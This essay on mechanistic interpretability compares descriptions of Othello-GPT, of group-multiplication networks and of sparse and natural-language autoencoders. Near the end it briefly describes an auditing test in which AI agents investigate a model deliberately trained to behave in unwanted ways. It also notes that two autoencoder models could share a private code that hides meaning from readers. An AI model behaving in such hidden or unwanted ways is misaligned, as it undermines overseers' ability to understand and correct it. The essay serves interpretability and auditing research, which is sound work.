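*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compared the two readings on the same network. Linear probes for black, white and empty were at most 75% accurate, while linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6%, slightly better than the nonlinear probe for colour (98.7%).

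The new reading also suggested a simpler intervention. No fixed direction can stand for "black", because a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. But there is a fixed direction for "mine", so a researcher can hand a disc to the current player by adding a multiple of one vector to the residual stream at each layer. Nanda and colleagues then counted the errors in the network's list of legal moves for the edited board:

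| Change to the board | Average errors without intervention | With the nonlinear probe | With one added vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The older method was already almost as accurate for flipping, so the main benefit was what the researchers could look for next. They found attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions) that attended only to the current player's moves, and others that attended only to the opponent's. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Late in the game, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggested that it has a second, simpler circuit for endgames, but they did not identify it.

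This is good evidence because the outcome was in doubt. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted a linear code, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both Othello papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical accuracies for the mine/yours probe. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that all seven learned the board layout, with similar features.

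Othello-GPT is also the best fit for Grosholz's term. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate exactly between the two readings, so they contain the same information, but only one makes the network's computation look simple. Nanda and colleagues warn that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". For example, gravitational force in Newton's law depends on the square of the distance. If a neuron encoded that square, we could say that it encodes distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly.

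### Three accounts of one multiplication table

In the second case, researchers disagreed about the steps of an algorithm that networks had learned. Three teams studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, trained to combine shuffles of five cards. Given two of the 120 possible shuffles, a network had to name the single shuffle with the same effect as doing one and then the other. Shuffles form a group, a set of operations that we can combine and undo.

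In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the networks multiply matrices. We can assign each shuffle g a matrix ρ(g) so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab is the combined shuffle. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation of the group, but we call it a "matrix code" here to avoid confusion with a network's representation of its inputs. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹. The score is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

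The output scores supported this account. Two matrix codes, one with 4 × 4 matrices and one that only records whether a shuffle is even or odd, explained 84.8% of the variance in the 120 scores. Discarding the remaining variance lowered the network's test error.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and came to a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort shuffles into cosets, such as the set of all shuffles that move card 1 to place 5. Some neurons detect whether the combined shuffle belongs to such a set.

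Suppose a neuron gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the value of the place where the first shuffle puts card 1 and subtracts the value of the place from which the second shuffle fills place 5. The result is zero exactly when these are the same place, meaning the combined shuffle moves card 1 to place 5. If the first shuffle moves card 1 to place 2 and the second fills place 5 from place 4, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4. The neuron is active, which rules out every answer that moves card 1 to place 5. A negative result also rules them out, but the ReLU turns it into zero, so the network needs other neurons to cover those cases. Checking all 25 combinations of card and place is enough to identify any shuffle.

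Both accounts predict the same pattern of output scores. For the 4 × 4 code, the trace of a shuffle's matrix is the number of cards that stay in place, minus one. The trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹ is therefore the number of cards that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. This trace is 4 when c is the right answer and at most 2 otherwise. A network could get these scores by multiplying matrices or by counting shared cosets, so we cannot tell from the scores which it does.

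The accounts disagree about the hidden layer. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication there, except for the even/odd code, whose "matrices" are single numbers. In their account, neurons detect whether a sum is zero. This predicts that replacing each ReLU with the absolute value will help, because ReLU also outputs zero for negative sums. The replacement lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this.

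The third account came from Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, who set out to reconcile the first two. They noticed that the 4 × 4 matrices move five evenly spaced vectors around among themselves, just as the shuffles move cards among five places. Call these vectors b₁ to b₅. In the example, the neuron's values for the five places are the inner products of these vectors with one fixed vector a. If the first shuffle moves card 1 to place p and the second fills place 5 from place q, the neuron computes

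ReLU(a·b_p − a·b_q).

The weights do come from a matrix code, as the matrix account proposed, and they sort the shuffles in the way the coset account described. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have the new form exactly when both observations hold.

The new account also explains why networks learn one 4 × 4 code much more often than another of the same size, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The first code moves a set of five vectors, so a full circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. The smallest set for the second code has ten vectors, so its full circuit needs 10² = 100 neurons.

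To test the explanations, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned each one into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a given network. The program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is above the others. It then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 5 points in the ideal network, and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. An incomplete explanation allows for larger differences, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower.

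| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy for 100 networks | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try all 14,400 pairs of shuffles | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset explanation | 0% | n/a |
| Vector explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The guarantees average 50.4%, but they are close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Many of the failures are networks that fit both earlier observations but not the vector explanation. The new account is therefore more complete, but it covers only about half the networks.

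The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues acknowledge that their program may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions about details the coset account left open, and they also wrote the program for their own explanation. But they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. The coset account therefore gained little support from passing those interventions, although they could have refuted it.

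The conflict helped here because it gave the third team its problem, but a new hypothesis also needs its own test. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) began with the hypothesis that networks doing clock arithmetic would use exact cosets. Often only one component of a network did, so the paper revised the hypothesis to "approximate cosets" and proposed testing it on other groups. The matrix description has remained useful for the separate question of what training finds. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies this question mathematically, using a simplified training procedure that learns the directions of the weights before their sizes.

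### Hypotheses from features and from sentences

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find hypotheses about data, without claiming to explain a network. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) cites Movva and colleagues (2025), among others, for applying SAEs to social science questions. A position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), recommends SAEs for discovering concepts nobody specified in advance.

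Suppose we want to know why some headlines get more clicks than others. We run the headlines through a language model and an SAE, look for features that are active more often in popular headlines, then read examples to see what activates each feature. If questions activate one of them, we can hypothesize that questions attract clicks. This is a claim about readers, so it can be true even if the language model has no separate feature for questions.

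When the goal is to generate hypotheses, it matters less that SAEs trained from different seeds find different features. A second dictionary may lead to a hypothesis that the first one missed, but it also produces more false leads. If none of 10,000 features is related to clicks, about 500 will still pass a 5% significance test by chance. Requiring a p-value below 0.05/10,000, or five in a million, keeps the probability of any false result below 5%. Two dictionaries of this size require 20,000 tests, which lowers the threshold to 2.5 in a million and makes a real but weak effect easier to miss. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* therefore combines large-scale hypothesis generation with large-scale testing. The test should also use headlines that were not used to choose the feature.

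*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, introduces a way to describe activations in ordinary sentences. The paper presents it as an addition to SAEs and attribution graphs (maps of how features influence one another and the output). Both of these older tools have taught the company a great deal, but their results are complex and still need interpreting.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two language models together. The first turns an activation into text, and the second turns the text back into an activation. Both are rewarded for making the reconstruction close to the original. This objective does not require the text to be readable or correct, but the paper reports that the texts read like plausible accounts of what is happening inside the network.

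Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a text is true. Suppose the first model swapped the words "red" and "blue", and the second swapped them back before reconstructing the activation. The reconstruction would be just as good, but the text would name the wrong colour each time. The two swaps cancel, like the matrices M and M⁻¹ that change a hidden layer without changing the output. Both models presumably start with the ordinary meanings of words, so a complete swap is unlikely, but reconstruction alone would not penalise it or any subtler private code the models shared.

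The texts can still be a good source of hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made to behave in unwanted ways. These agents did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. An investigator can read a sentence, form a suspicion and check it by other means, such as questioning the model or changing the activation.

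### Pluralism and the search for one decomposition

Explanatory pluralists hold that a complex system may need several explanations, none of which can replace the others. Their opponents want one true decomposition of a network into the parts it really uses. Peng and colleagues developed a theory of atomic features to try to specify when such a decomposition could exist. One practical reason to want it is that someone who has to remove a dangerous ability from a network needs to know which parts produce it, and two explanations that name different parts may imply different repairs.

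The philosophers Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, defend ambiguity on more modest grounds. Critics want to abandon or sharpen the term "neural representation" because neuroscientists use it in so many ways. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa reply that the term is meant to help explain how nervous systems perceive, remember and decide. Nobody yet knows whether good explanations will refer to single neurons, to networks or to changes over time, so a precise definition now could exclude the right answer.

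They argue that research can't go ahead without ambiguity at this stage, but they don't claim that ambiguity produces discoveries. They accept that it may help scientists combine different methods, but think this isn't enough to justify it. They also reject uses of the term that serve only social or professional gain. A commenter on their essay asks how scientists will recognise success if they can't say what a successful explanation looks like.

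This question is easier to answer for artificial networks, because researchers can set tests in advance. They can check whether an explanation predicts the effect of an intervention, or whether it guarantees the network's accuracy. The shuffling networks suggest that tolerating several descriptions is most useful early on. If everyone had accepted the matrix account in 2023, researchers might not have noticed the cosets. But the disagreement was productive because Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to resolve it. If they had been content to call both accounts valid in their own way, they would have had no reason to look for the vectors that connect the two.

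Pluralism is easier to defend when the descriptions answer different questions. A person checking a record of an Othello game needs the discs labelled by colour, while a researcher editing the network's activations needs them labelled "mine" and "yours". Both descriptions can be kept because an exact rule translates between them.

### Would one description have done as well?

These case histories favour successes, because a researcher who learns nothing from an unusual description is unlikely to write a paper about it. We therefore can't tell how often trying one helps, though Feynman's warning to people who take up unfashionable views suggests that it often doesn't. The two best cases also involve small networks whose tasks have exact rules. Researchers knew the board and the multiplication table in advance, so they had a good idea of which variables to look for and could check every answer.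 Nobody has a similar list of variables for a language model.

Even in the Othello case, it is hard to say how much the second description contributed. Nanda already expected networks to encode features linearly, and found the clue by examining individual neurons. A researcher with the same expectation who had never heard of the nonlinear probe might have made the same discovery. But Nanda says the conflict between the nonlinear result and this expectation was the reason for the investigation.

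The auditing test is closer to an experiment because it compares agents that have the text descriptions with baselines. But those agents might have done better because the texts are a better description than the alternatives, not because they had an additional description.

In a direct test, the organisers would plant mechanisms in networks and give similar teams the same networks, time and compute. Some teams would get a single description, such as one SAE or one set of texts, and others would get several. Each description would also have to go to some team on its own, so that the organisers could separate the benefit of having several from the benefit of having the best one. They would then count each team's hypotheses that passed tests on new inputs, and measure the time it spent on those that failed.
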